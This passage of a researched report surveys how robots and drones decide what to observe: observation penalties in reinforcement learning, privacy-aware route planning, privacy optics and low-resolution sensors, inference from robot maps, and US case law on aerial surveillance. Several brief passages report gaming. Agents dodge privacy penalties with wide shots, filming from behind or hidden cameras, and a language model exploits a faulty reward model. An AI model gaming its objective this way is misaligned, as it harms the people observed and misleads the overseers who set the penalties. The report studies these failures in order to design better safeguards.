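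A penalty for looking also deters the robot less as the task becomes more important. If the owner doubles the loss for waking someone, the camera's advantage in the original bedroom rises to 0.6, and a penalty of 0.5 no longer deters the robot from using it. A budget would still limit the number of looks, but it gives the robot no reason to skip a useful look that the budget allows. A designer can combine the two, as *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) does when it penalizes an agent for each check of a hidden fact and caps the number of checks per run.

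Most research on information penalties uses them to limit what an outsider learns, not what the machine learns. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) restricts how much an agent's actions reveal about private variables. In *Active Privacy-utility Trade-off Against a Hypothesis Testing Adversary*, Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz (2021) consider a user who releases data in return for a service while keeping the recipient's confidence about a secret below a set level.

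To protect people from the machine itself, *Y* has to be the machine's own observations. *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) calculates an agent's remaining uncertainty about a secret in this way, but its agent tries to minimise that uncertainty. A designer could reverse the sign, so that the agent is penalised for learning the secret. Unlike the panda robot's fixed bound, a penalty still lets the agent learn the secret if the reward is large enough.

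### Learning when to pay

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent which observations are worth making. The standard model is the action-contingent noiselessly observable Markov decision process, or ACNO-MDP, which Nam, Fleming and Brunskill introduced in 2021. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides whether to measure the state of the world. Measuring doesn't change the state, but it reduces the agent's reward by *c*. The agent sees the exact state if it measures and nothing if it doesn't.

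Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, split the decision in two. The agent first chooses its action as if it would soon know the state for certain. It then calculates whether measuring is worthwhile:

*MV = −c + γ Σₛ b′(s) [maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_b)]*

Here *b′* is the agent's belief about where its action will lead, *Q* is the long-run reward for each possible next action, *a_b* is the best next action without looking, and *γ* discounts later rewards. The formula gives the value of information minus *c*, the penalty for measuring. Suppose the agent could be in either of two states, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a different action earns a point in each. Without measuring, the agent expects 0.8 points. With measuring, it expects 1 − *c*, so it should measure if *c* is at most 0.2. Krale and colleagues prove that their shortcut never loses more than the penalty for measuring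 at every step.

They tested it on a task where a first move succeeds eight times in ten. The agent can't tell whether the move succeeded unless it measures. It can then finish, which earns 1 point after a success and nothing after a failure, or go back and try again. Each measurement carries a penalty, and measuring is worthwhile up to a penalty of 0.16. The trained agent measured 1.34 times per run at a penalty of 0.05, 1.14 times at 0.10, and 0.16 times at 0.20. At some penalties just below the threshold, all the algorithms stopped measuring, although measuring would still have raised their expected score.

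*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier algorithm that stopped measuring after training, regardless of the size of the penalty for measuring. Krale and colleagues found that the algorithm gave measuring and not measuring the same credit for later rewards but subtracted a penalty only for measuring. Fixing this flaw would remove the agent's restraint. On a small grid where the agent sometimes slid an extra square, it averaged 0.41 points, compared with 0.75 for an act-then-measure agent that measured 2.65 times per run.

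A robot that moves with its camera on observes as it moves, without deciding separately to look. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) gives each action its own probability of revealing the state. A designer could use such a model to penalize a movement according to what it is likely to reveal. But an observation in this model reveals the whole state, so the agent can't choose a less detailed observation that would be enough for the task.

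### When measuring does harm later

Setting a fixed penalty for each observation requires knowing in advance how much harm it does. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) let the agent learn this instead. In their model, measuring reveals a hidden state and incurs no immediate penalty, but it can make later states worse.

Their example is HeartSteps, a digital programme that encourages people to be active. Each day the agent decides whether to send a survey asking how committed the user is to being active, and then whether to send a walking suggestion. Too many messages make the user less engaged, so later suggestions work less well. The advantage of measuring has two parts:

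*E[V₁(u) − V₀(u)] + (E[V₀(u)] − V₀(b))*

*V₁* and *V₀* are the best long-run rewards the agent can expect after measuring and after not measuring. *u* is the true hidden state, *b* is the agent's belief about it, and the averages are over that belief. The first part is the delayed effect, which can be negative. The second part is the immediate benefit of knowing the state, which is never negative.

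The agent doesn't know at the start how users respond, so it keeps many weighted guesses about the user's past commitment. For each guess, it draws a plausible set of rules for how that user behaves. Guesses that fit new evidence gain weight, and when the user answers a survey, the answer replaces the current value in every guess. The agent then uses regression to estimate the long-run value of each choice. It draws the regression coefficients at random from their plausible range, which makes it try options it is unsure about.

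Gao and colleagues tested this on 42 simulated users, each built from a real participant's data, and repeated every test 50 times. When surveys did no harm, an agent that always sent them did best, and the learning agent was close behind. The paper labels its two levels of harm inconsistently, so the lower and higher levels described here are inferred from the order of its plots. At the lower level, the learning agent clearly did best, as long as the user's commitment mattered enough to the choice of suggestion. At the higher level, an agent that never sent surveys did best overall, although the learning agent was gaining on it by the end.

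This is reasonable evidence, though only from simulation, that an agent can learn to ask less without anyone setting a penalty for asking. The reward was the user's commitment to exercise, so the agent learned only about harm that reduced this commitment. If a user found the questions humiliating but kept walking, the agent's reward would not have fallen. As with the quieter drone, the formula also doesn't discourage secret observation. The delayed effect is zero if people don't notice the measurement, so an agent trained this way could learn to prefer a hidden camera to a survey.

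### Routes that keep people out of the picture

A motion planner normally minimises the length of a robot's path, but it can also penalise filming people. In *Robots as AI Double Agents*, Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) multiplied the length of each stretch of path by a weight *w* if the camera would see a privacy region, such as the space around someone's head, and divided it by *w* otherwise. With a weight of 5, a metre travelled with a privacy region in view counts as much as 25 metres without one, so the robot will take a long detour to avoid a short stretch of filming.

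They simulated a robot arm with a camera on its wrist, working opposite one or three people, and a mobile robot with a camera on its head, moving among nine people. With the ordinary planner, the arm's camera had at least one of the three people in view for about a quarter of the arm's movement on average. With the privacy weights, the share fell below 0.25 per cent in every scene, and the paths stayed relatively short.

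The same change can make a robot spy on people if the weights are reversed. When the researchers did this with a strength of only 2, the cameras pointed at people for more than 58 per cent of the path on average, and the paths were less than 1.4 times as long as ordinary ones. Anyone able to edit the cost function could do this, and the robot would still finish its work.

The simulated people stood still, and the planner was given their positions. A real robot would have to find people first, and as Shome and colleagues write, "a robot that avoids you is also tracking you". A cruder sensor might be enough to find them, but the study did not test this.

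Designers often treat private areas as no-fly zones for drones. *Advanced Algorithms for Autonomous Guidance of Solar-powered UAVs* (2024) points out that if these areas cover much of the map, there may be no route left. It therefore bans flight only over the areas with the highest privacy risk and adds a penalty for flying over the other private areas.

In *PANav*, Yu, Kasaei and Cao (2024) used a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to judge which route is most private. Their robot carries something sensitive, such as a classified file, through an office building. Software draws the possible corridor routes on a floor plan, GPT-4 Turbo chooses among them five times, and the robot takes the route chosen most often. The researchers compared these routes with the shortest ones on three trips in each of three buildings.

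| Building | Increase in path length | Fall in privacy risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Area 3 | 47% | 50% |
| Area 4 | 62% | 53% |
| Area 5a | 51% | 35% (25% in the paper's text) |

The extra distance is considerable, and the benefit is doubtful. The risk score depends on distance from offices and meeting rooms, not on who was there or what the robot's camera saw. As printed, the formula gives the highest risk to the places farthest from those rooms, which seems to contradict the paper's aim of avoiding busy offices. The method is also meant mainly to keep people from seeing the file. A quiet corridor may help with that, but the robot could still film everyone it passes.

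It is also unclear how well such models judge privacy in physical spaces. Earlier tests used only text, so *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, introduced a simulated test environment with sight and sound.

### Who sets the price, and on what?

In practice, whoever builds or runs the machine usually sets the penalty for watching people. *Contextual dependency of office privacy*, from the research company Naver Labs Europe, proposes an interface through which the service owners of office robots set and adjust privacy rules. These owners may know the building well, but they also benefit when the robot works faster. An employee who wants a penalty ten times higher has no way to enter that preference.

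A published penalty for observing people means little without the rest of the objective. If a manufacturer multiplies every task reward by ten and leaves this penalty unchanged, the machine will look far more often. A useful disclosure would state how much task performance the machine gives up to avoid filming one person.

The right penalty for an observation may also change during a single task. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026) found in two user studies that the camera resolution people preferred changed as a robot got closer to sensitive objects. A fixed penalty per observation would not reflect that change.

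Setting a separate penalty for each observation also fails to account for what the observations reveal together. Suppose 5 per cent of homes have someone with diabetes, and a robot can notice three things: a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen. Suppose each is four times as likely in those homes and, for simplicity, that they are otherwise independent. The robot should put the probability of diabetes at 17 per cent after noticing one, 46 per cent after two and 77 per cent after three. A fixed penalty would be the same for each observation, and a list of sensitive objects might leave out the diet.

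*Privacy-aware Minimum Error Probability Estimation* (2018) showed a similar effect with simulated sensors. Each sensor sent only its estimate of a harmless variable, but the recipient could infer a private variable more accurately as it received more estimates. An information penalty on the whole record would address this, but only for secrets that the designer had named and could relate to everything the machine might see.

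Whatever the designer penalizes, the agent may find a way to reduce the penalty without protecting anyone. If the objective penalizes each look, the agent can take one wide, detailed picture instead of several narrow ones. If it penalizes each face the agent's software detects, the agent can film people from behind or in conditions where the detector fails.

When Wang trained a language model on arithmetic using a faulty proxy for correctness, a scoring model that it could exploit, the language model's accuracy fell from 82 to 32 per cent. When Wang checked 5 per cent of the answers and used the results to correct the reward, accuracy reached 98 per cent, the same as with every answer checked. An operator could similarly have people inspect a random sample of what a robot recorded. But recordings are harder to judge than arithmetic, because an inspector can't always tell from a picture whether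 the person in it minds being recorded. Inspecting the picture also intrudes further on that person's privacy.

"Privacy" in an objective may not refer to the people observed. In *TRACE* (2026), several robots choose the views that would most improve their shared knowledge of a scene, while each keeps its map private from the others. This definition of privacy does not protect a person who appears in the maps.

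### Learning what people mind

A robot could learn the price from the people it serves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, propose that it maximise

*E[Σₜ γᵗ (R_task − λ C_privacy(sₜ, Iₜ, aₜ))]*

The privacy cost depends on the situation *sₜ*, the robot's action *aₜ* and *Iₜ*, what the robot has inferred about the user. Because it depends on *Iₜ*, the cost can penalise the robot for inferring from harmless objects that the user has, for example, diabetes. The situation includes the elements of contextual integrity.

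The robot learns both the cost and the weight *λ* from feedback. A user might give an instruction in advance ("Never look at the documents on my desk"), correct the robot afterwards, or hint by turning it away or lowering their voice. The framework is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to software that makes recommendations in conversation. One reason it gives is that people tire of managing privacy settings and often act in ways that don't match the privacy preferences they state. Both are position papers, and neither tests the method.

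Suppose a robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that its owner minds being filmed at a desk. It assumes that an owner who minds would turn it away 60 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't mind would do so 10 per cent of the time. If the owner turns it away once, the probability that they mind rises to 86 per cent. The robot can therefore learn a lot from one gesture, but it may have to film the gesture to do so.

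Suppose a guest sits at the desk on three occasions and never turns the robot away. Under the same assumptions, the robot calculates only an 8 per cent chance that the guest minds. But the guest may not know that the gesture means anything, or may be too polite to push someone else's robot. Their silence would then be no evidence of consent, but the robot would treat it as consent and become more intrusive. A passer-by under a drone has even less opportunity to give feedback.

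As proposed, the method would therefore mainly serve the user. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a rule learned in a home office may fail when a guest is there, and that people in the same home may disagree. A parent may want the robot to monitor a room while a teenager wants to be left alone, and the researchers leave open whose preference should count. They also warn that someone could deliberately train an agent to ignore ethical limits.

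A designer could start with a high privacy penalty for observing anyone who isn't the user, and prevent the user's feedback from lowering it. Surveys of people who have been guests in homes with robots could help set its starting value. The robot would still have to tell guests from residents, and if it did so by recognising faces, it would have to identify people to protect their privacy.

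## Does a more limited sensor or a reduced record protect people?

A sensor that records less detail protects people even if somebody changes the machine's software, because no program can retrieve detail the sensor never recorded. A privacy penalty is less secure, since anyone who can edit the machine's objective can delete the penalty. But the sensor limits only the detail in each picture, and a machine that chooses its own viewpoint can get more by moving closer or taking many pictures.

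Designers can also reduce the data later, by masking parts of the picture, processing it on the device or passing on only a summary. People then have to trust the software that handles the data before it is reduced.

### Optics that never form a picture

An ordinary lens sends the light from each point in a scene to one point on the sensor. A privacy optic spreads that light over many pixels, in a pattern called its point spread function, so the sensor records a smear instead of a face. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes an optic called PrivHAR, whose designers trained it to defeat face recognition. A face recogniser did little better than chance on its images, but another program could still identify what people were doing.

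A picture that looks unreadable may still identify someone. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) examined this risk using simulated pictures of eyes from a camera with a fixed mask instead of a lens. It assumed that attackers knew the mask's optical pattern, and concluded that such pictures do not protect identity by default.

A machine that steers its own camera can also learn to reverse the blur from a fixed optic. If it points the camera at a small bright light in a dark room, the picture is the optic's point spread function, which software can use to remove much of the blur. *Encryption and Authentication with a Lensless Camera Based on a Programmable Mask* (2025) warns that a fixed mask stops protecting privacy once an attacker has this function, and proposes a mask that the operator can change after a leak.

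Lian, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing*, show that a fixed optic cannot both keep a scene private and let someone recover it later. They divide the scene into separate components of detail, each of which the optic transmits with some strength *s*. The information that reaches the sensor, in bits, is at most

*Σ ½ log₂(1 + s²P ÷ σ²)*

where *P* is the power of a component and *σ²* is the noise. If the optic transmits a component clearly, anyone who knows the optic can recover it. If the optic blocks the component, nobody can.

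The same formula shows how much a robot can gain by looking repeatedly. Suppose the optic weakens a component until *s²P ÷ σ²* is only 0.15, so that one picture carries at most 0.1 bits about it. Averaging 100 pictures of a motionless scene cuts *σ²* to a hundredth, which raises the ratio to 15 and the limit to 2 bits. Only components that the optic blocks completely stay hidden from a robot that stands still. Moving closer can reveal some of those too, because it enlarges fine details until the blur no longer hides them.

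Lian and colleagues built a camera that changes its blur at random for every picture and encrypts the settings. Anyone with the settings can reconstruct the scene. The researchers tested the camera on 2,578 pictures of faces, scoring how reliably a face-matching program rated two pictures of the same person as more alike than pictures of two different people. Guessing would score 0.5, and reconstructions made with the settings scored 0.91. A face detector found almost no faces in the raw pictures. A neural network trained to undo the blur without the settings recovered some detectable faces, which scored 0.67, so the protection is strong but incomplete.

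The blur must be wide enough to hide facial features but narrow enough to allow later recovery. If a robot halves its distance to a face, the features become about twice as large on the sensor, so the blur must be twice as wide to hide them. No blur can meet both conditions once the robot is close enough. A robot that needs clear pictures to find its way would also need the blur settings, so the blur would not protect people from the robot's own software. The design is better suited to a camera that records in case someone has to review an incident, such as damage to a rented flat.

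### Fewer pixels, or only depth

A simpler option is a camera with very few pixels. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*, had a robot search for a sofa, chair, table or painting using colour pictures of 16 × 16 pixels. It succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, compared with 37 of 40 for a system that used 384 × 384 pixels. This difference could easily be chance, and the true loss may be smaller or larger.

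The robot relied heavily on movement. At each stop it turned in a full circle, taking ten pictures. Once it found its target, it approached in steps of 20 centimetres until the target filled at least 40 per cent of the picture. A robot can approach a person or a letter in the same way.

To test privacy, the researchers showed a vision-language model 130 pictures of faces, bank cards, passports and private chats. At 16 × 16 pixels, the model judged none of the private information readable, but it still judged that about half the pictures contained some, sometimes because it could make out the outline of a card.

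A low-resolution picture reveals more when the camera is closer. In a 16-pixel-wide picture from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a face 16 centimetres across is less than one pixel wide at 3 metres and between five and six pixels wide at 40 centimetres. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* measured this effect with a similar model. For 32 × 32 pictures, its score for how unrecognisable private content was fell from 0.80 beyond 3 metres to 0.70 at about 1 metre and 0.40 at 30 to 45 centimetres. The 16 × 16 pictures scored best at every distance. The paper suggests lowering the resolution as the robot approaches, but a robot that can switch resolutions needs a sensor capable of the higher one, and software then controls when it is used.

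Two poor pictures of a face can also reveal more together than either one alone. Hwang, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification*, reconstructed faces from close-ups of 32 × 32 pixels. They used a face-recognition network to compare each reconstruction with the real face, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.674 with one picture and 0.792 with two. These close-ups show a face in far more detail than a 16 × 16 picture of a whole room, so the result does not show that the furniture-finding robot could recognise people.

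A depth sensor measures distance instead of colour, so it doesn't record ink on a flat page. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB*, Huang, Daniel and colleagues (2026) combined detailed depth images with colour pictures of 16 × 12 pixels. Text-reading software recovered 331 of 384 pieces of text from ordinary colour pictures, but none from the depth images, the tiny colour pictures or a neural network's reconstruction from both.

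A vision-language model identified hair colour, eye colour and whether someone wore glasses with 95 per cent accuracy from ordinary pictures, but with 0 per cent accuracy from the depth images or the tiny colour pictures. Guesses about whether a person wears glasses would be right some of the time, so the model probably declined to answer. An attacker willing to guess might do better. Depth images still show the shapes of bodies and rooms.

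The robot in this study located five of six pieces of furniture and doors in a real room. However, the system was less accurate in unfamiliar surroundings. It scored 41.2 out of 100 for labelling objects in a set of room images it had not trained on, compared with 50.6 for a system with full colour.

In both robot projects, software shrank full-size colour pictures to simulate the low-resolution camera. The results are good evidence that a robot can do useful work with little visual detail, but neither project tested how a real low-resolution sensor would perform.

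### Masks and processing on the device

A mask hides part of a picture that the camera has already formed. On a fixed camera, an installer only has to black out a neighbour's window once. On a drone or a camera that turns, software has to locate the window in every new picture, and a small error in the machine's estimated position uncovers part of it. A drone may also see into the same room through a door that nobody thought to mask.

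Protection also depends on the method of masking. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, found that attackers could reverse standard face blurring well enough to break privacy. Replacing the face with large, uniform squares protected people better if the squares were the right size. Huang, Pan and colleagues also point out that an intruder could copy the original picture before the software masks it, as with the panda robot's readings.

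A manufacturer can process pictures on the device and never upload them. This would have kept the picture that a test Roomba took in a bathroom from the workers who shared it, but iRobot was collecting pictures from its test robots to train its software. On-device processing also doesn't limit where a robot goes or what it learns. The robot could still enter a bedroom, recognise two people and send their names to a server without a picture. The manufacturer can also use a software update to change what the device sends.

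### Three maps of the same home

Even a record with no pictures, names or labels can reveal private facts. Recovering such facts after someone has removed the explicit private fields is called residual inference. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) measured it for the data that a home robot might send to an outside planning service. They used 120 simulated household scenes, training their attacks on 80, choosing the best versions on another 20 and testing those on the last 20.

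For navigation, they compared three maps of the space where the robot could move. The metric map gave positions and distances to scale. The normalised map kept the shape of the space but removed its real size and location. The topological map showed only which points connected to which, like an underground railway map. None of the maps named any objects. The robot completed all 1,000 test trips with each map, and the average route length was the same for all three.

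Xu and Ayday then measured linkability, how often an attacker can match a map to the home it came from. The attacker had one map from each of the 20 test scenes and received an altered copy of one of them, with 30 per cent of its features missing and noise added to the numbers. Random guessing would score 0.05, or one correct match in 20.

Xu and Ayday scored other attacks with F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the attacker's guesses that are right with the share of the category's members that the attacker finds. A perfect attack scores 1. They averaged the scores across categories so that rare ones counted as much as common ones.

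| Map | Linkability | Linkability in the second set of homes | F1 for room type | F1 for presence of private objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.736 | 0.928 |
| Normalised | 0.532 | 0.573 | 0.479 | 0.412 |
| Topological | 0.782 | 0.497 | 0.558 | 0.567 |
| Simple guess | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.444 |

In the first set, the topological map was easier to match than the normalised one, although it contained less explicit information about the space. The pattern of connections in a home can apparently be distinctive. When Xu and Ayday repeated the navigation test on 120 other simulated houses, the normalised map was easier to match than the topological one, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The metric map was the easiest to match in both sets. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to avoid sending metric maps when another kind will do, but they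 cannot assume that the sparsest map is the safest.

An attack that used only some of the information in the metric map scored 0.405 for detecting private objects, slightly worse than the simple guess. An attack that could use the full layout scored 0.928. A company that tested only the weaker attack could wrongly conclude that the map was safe.

Xu and Ayday also tested ways to tell a planner which object the robot should approach. An attacker's F1 score for inferring the object's category was 1.000 when the robot sent a label such as "bed", but 0.077 when the robot identified the object itself and sent only the region where it was. The robot succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time with either method. But the planner also needed the layout of the home, from which the attacker could still infer the type of room (0.644) and the presence of private objects (0.913). Hiding the target's name did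 not change either score.

In a third task, avoiding collisions, the robot sent unlabelled boxes showing the position and size of each obstacle. The attacker could often infer what the objects were from these boxes, with an F1 of 0.704. Rounding the measurements to one decimal place reduced the F1 to 0.556, but also reduced collision-checking accuracy from 1.000 to 0.950. The attacker identified the room type perfectly with and without rounding.

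Xu and Ayday assume that the robot's own perception can be trusted completely. The robot may see and store everything, and the protection applies only to what it sends out. They matched altered copies of maps, whereas a real attacker might have to match maps from separate visits, which could be harder. But they did not test what an attacker could learn from several exports together, and a robot that explores every day could send a long series.

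### Smaller data sets and old expectations

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, found a similar problem in ordinary data sets. They removed as many individual values as possible while keeping the data useful for training a model, which is one reading of the legal duty to hold only necessary data. An attacker who knew the original records then tried to find each one in the reduced set. The risk score was 1 if the attacker always ranked the right record first.

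For a set of handwritten digits, the risk score stayed close to 1 under most methods even after they had removed about 80 per cent of the data, because the remaining pixels still distinguished one image from another. When Ganesh and colleagues also penalised keeping the most distinctive values, the risk fell by more than half with the same loss of accuracy. Data minimisation can therefore protect privacy, but the designer has to measure the risk as well as the amount of data.

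Making values less precise, for example by replacing an exact age with a range, may work better than deleting some of them. *From Principle to Practice* (2023) tested this approach and found that it gave valuable protection even against attackers with a lot of other information. The two studies used different methods and attacks, so their results don't conflict.

### What a hardware limit guarantees

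A robot whose only camera has 16 × 16 pixels can't read a letter from across the room, even if an intruder takes control of it or its software is updated. A software rule can't guarantee this on a robot with a detailed camera, because someone may change the rule or it may fail. But the low-resolution camera's guarantee depends on distance, because the same robot might read the letter by sweeping its camera just above the page and joining the pictures. To prevent this, a designer would also have to limit how close the camera can get or how many pictures the robot can combine, and software would usually have to enforce those limits.

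A limited sensor can't handle new tasks that need more detail. A robot that can find a sofa with 16 × 16 pixels can't read a medicine label for an owner whose eyesight has failed, and no software update will fix that. A manufacturer that expects such requests has a reason to fit a detailed camera at the start and reduce its pictures in software, but this gives up the guarantee that a limited sensor provides. A detachable camera could be a reasonable compromise. The owner could attach it to read the label and remove it afterwards, and guests could see whether it was there.

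## What do laws and policies say about where a machine may look?

A rule can apply when a machine aims its sensor, when it records, when somebody searches the recording, or for as long as somebody keeps it. A machine that chooses what to observe does so when it aims. American courts have put their firmest recent limits on searching recordings. Much of their law on aiming dates from the 1980s, when the observer was usually an officer looking out of an aircraft.

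### Aiming

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for anything courts count as a search. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police in Santa Clara had a tip that a man was growing marijuana behind two high fences. Officers flew over in a private plane at 1,000 feet, recognised the plants with the naked eye and photographed them. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was not a search, because anyone flying in public airspace could have seen the same thing.

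*Florida v. Riley* (1989) extended this to an officer in a helicopter at 400 feet who looked through gaps in a greenhouse roof. No opinion had a majority. Justice O'Connor, who cast the deciding vote, asked whether the public flew at that height often enough for the owner to expect it. Under that test, people lose protection as low-flying drones become common.

The San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 10.12 DPA Rec Grid and SFPD Responses*, a table of answers to a city oversight agency, relies on this reasoning. It describes drones in public airspace as extensions of officers' own eyes and says they generally don't violate the Fourth Amendment. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office, in *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), objects that neither case dealt with repeated, technologically enhanced drone flights not prompted by a particular incident. The oversight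 agency told the police that no controlling case law existed.

The Supreme Court has restricted where police may aim thermal imagers. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that pointing one at a house from the street is a search, because the device revealed details of the interior and was not in general public use. This could matter for San Francisco's drones, which transmit both thermal and colour video.

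Some states set stricter limits than federal law. In *People v. Cook* (1985), California's highest court held that police violated the state constitution by examining an enclosed back garden from an aircraft without a warrant. It rejected the argument that this was just a form of street patrol. But the ruling has little effect on criminal trials, because a 1982 ballot measure generally stops California courts from excluding evidence that federal law would admit. Florida requires a warrant before police use a drone to gather evidence. Exceptions include imminent danger to life and, since 2021, aerial views of crowds of 50 or more people.

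A 2021 California law, AB 481, limits what police may use drones for. It classes drones as military equipment, so a police department must list their purposes and authorised uses in a policy that elected officials approve. The department needs fresh approval before it uses a drone for a new purpose or in a new manner. According to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026), this requirement has helped turn routine local hearings into fierce public arguments.

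Laws of this kind mostly govern why police may launch a drone, not where its camera points during the flight. If software steers a drone around a block to keep a burglar in view, the purpose remains lawful even if the camera passes many bedrooms.

### Recording

American police face few legal limits on when a drone may record once it is lawfully in the air. Police in *Ciraolo* photographed the garden, and the photographs did not change the outcome of the case.

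Baltimore went much further in 2020 with a six-month trial of surveillance planes. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit appeal court's judgment on the trial, describes several planes flying fixed orbits with cameras that photographed about 32 square miles every second. The planes covered around 90 per cent of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, weather permitting. Each person or vehicle appeared as a single pixel in the images.

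The planes filmed almost everyone outdoors, so nobody had to decide whom to film. The choice of whom to track came later, when police asked a contractor about a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking. Analysts found the dots near the scene and followed them backwards and forwards in time. They could then follow anyone those people had met. Where a dot passed a street camera or plate reader, the analysts could add a picture from the ground.

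The contract required the single pixel and the restriction to daylight, although the cameras were capable of more. But even one pixel can be enough to identify someone if the record is long enough, because a dot that leaves the same house every morning is probably someone who lives there.

### Searching the record

The Supreme Court had already treated long location records differently from a brief sighting in public. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location data from mobile networks without a warrant. The court held 5–4 that obtaining seven days or more of such data was a search. Passers-by may see a person walk down a street, but they don't see everywhere that person goes for four months.

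A Fourth Circuit panel upheld Baltimore's aerial surveillance programme in November 2020. According to *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021), the panel reasoned that people had no legitimate expectation of privacy in what the planes recorded, because the planes tracked them only as dots and only for short periods. The full court reversed this decision 8–7 in June 2021. It held that accessing the data was a search, because the data let police deduce facts from the whole of people's movements, and that doing so without a warrant was unconstitutional.

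Judge Wilkinson stressed Baltimore's murder rate in his dissent, and Chief Judge Gregory replied in a concurrence that this view of the city's violence was too simple. Judge Niemeyer wrote separately that the ruling was the "most stunning example of judicial overreach" in 31 years on the court, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*. The narrow vote makes it hard to predict how other courts would rule on a smaller programme.

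In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that police conducted a search when they obtained phone location data from Google, even though the data covered only a short period. Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union had used a geofence warrant, which demands data on phones that were near a place at a given time. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the dispute was over a few hours of location data rather than days or months. The court did not decide whether the search was lawful. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment* reports that the case went back to the Fourth Circuit to settle whether it was reasonable.

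*Chatrie* may strengthen challenges to licence-plate networks, which also let police pick one person's movements out of a record of everyone's. In January 2026, before that decision, a federal judge in Virginia ruled for the city of Norfolk, finding that its Flock plate readers could not track all of a person's movements. A network with more cameras might fail the same test, so the legality of each new camera could depend on how many the city already has.

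These rulings give less protection to someone a drone is following live. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed police to trail a car on public roads using a radio beeper, because the driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy in such a journey. Following one car with a drone for an hour is more like that than like searching a city-wide database. The Public Defender's Office, which opposes drone patrols, accepts that *Chatrie* does not make every brief drone flight a search.

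### Keeping it

San Francisco's police must delete "public footage", meaning footage with no value as evidence, within 30 days, unless a captain orders them to keep it longer for an open criminal investigation. A privacy advocate quoted by San Francisco Public Press prefers Oakland's rule, which allows only five days. San Francisco also keeps licence-plate photographs longer than other Bay Area cities, as Solinsky Duryea (2026) reports in *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer*. The police say a 2023 city ordinance leaves them no choice, though the city's supervisors could amend it.

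A short retention period limits later searches but does not protect against a leak of live video. According to the Public Defender's Office, the link that exposed San Francisco's drone feeds was open for roughly six months. 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026) reports that a police captain told the city's police commission that the department did not know whether anyone else had watched the feeds. Deletion also achieves little if another agency already has a copy and keeps it under looser rules.

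### San Francisco's drone order

In March 2024, San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, which exempted police drones from the city's surveillance ordinance. The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, then approved a list of uses under AB 481 that included vehicle pursuits and active criminal investigations but not patrols. The Public Defender's Office points out that the police department's report for 2025 listed patrols among its drone deployments. The supervisors accepted that report by resolution in 2026, but the office argues that AB 481 requires them to pass an ordinance before a new use begins.

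The San Francisco Police Department's June 2026 draft policy, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, would have allowed drones "in any situation in which a member may be deployed". It prohibited a few uses, such as harassment, personal business, using the drone as a weapon, and monitoring people because of their race or religion. Pilots would have had to take "reasonable precautions" against inadvertently recording private areas, but the draft did not specify when to turn the camera away or what to do with such recordings.

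Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, objected in September that the draft put vague limits on a powerful tool. They warned that it could lead to untargeted surveillance of the whole city, and that the police had expanded drone use faster than their written policy. The Public Defender's Office explained that when a drone answers a call, the reported incident determines where it flies, what the pilot looks for and when the flight should end. On patrol, the office said, a drone can watch people first and find a reason to investigate them afterwards.

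The department left eight of the oversight agency's nine recommendations out of the order and promised to put the ninth, on audits, in a separate document. In refusing tighter rules, it argued that a drone is merely a tool, that officers who fly one must already obey the rules that bind other officers, and that city law already limits how long footage may be kept. It said it had no interest in monitoring protesters, whom a separate order covers. It also noted that Proposition E had passed with 54 per cent of the vote, and said it would welcome guidance from the courts. The police chief waived a round of community consultation, citing earlier public feedback and a need for immediate action (Lew, 2026, in *DGO 10.12*).

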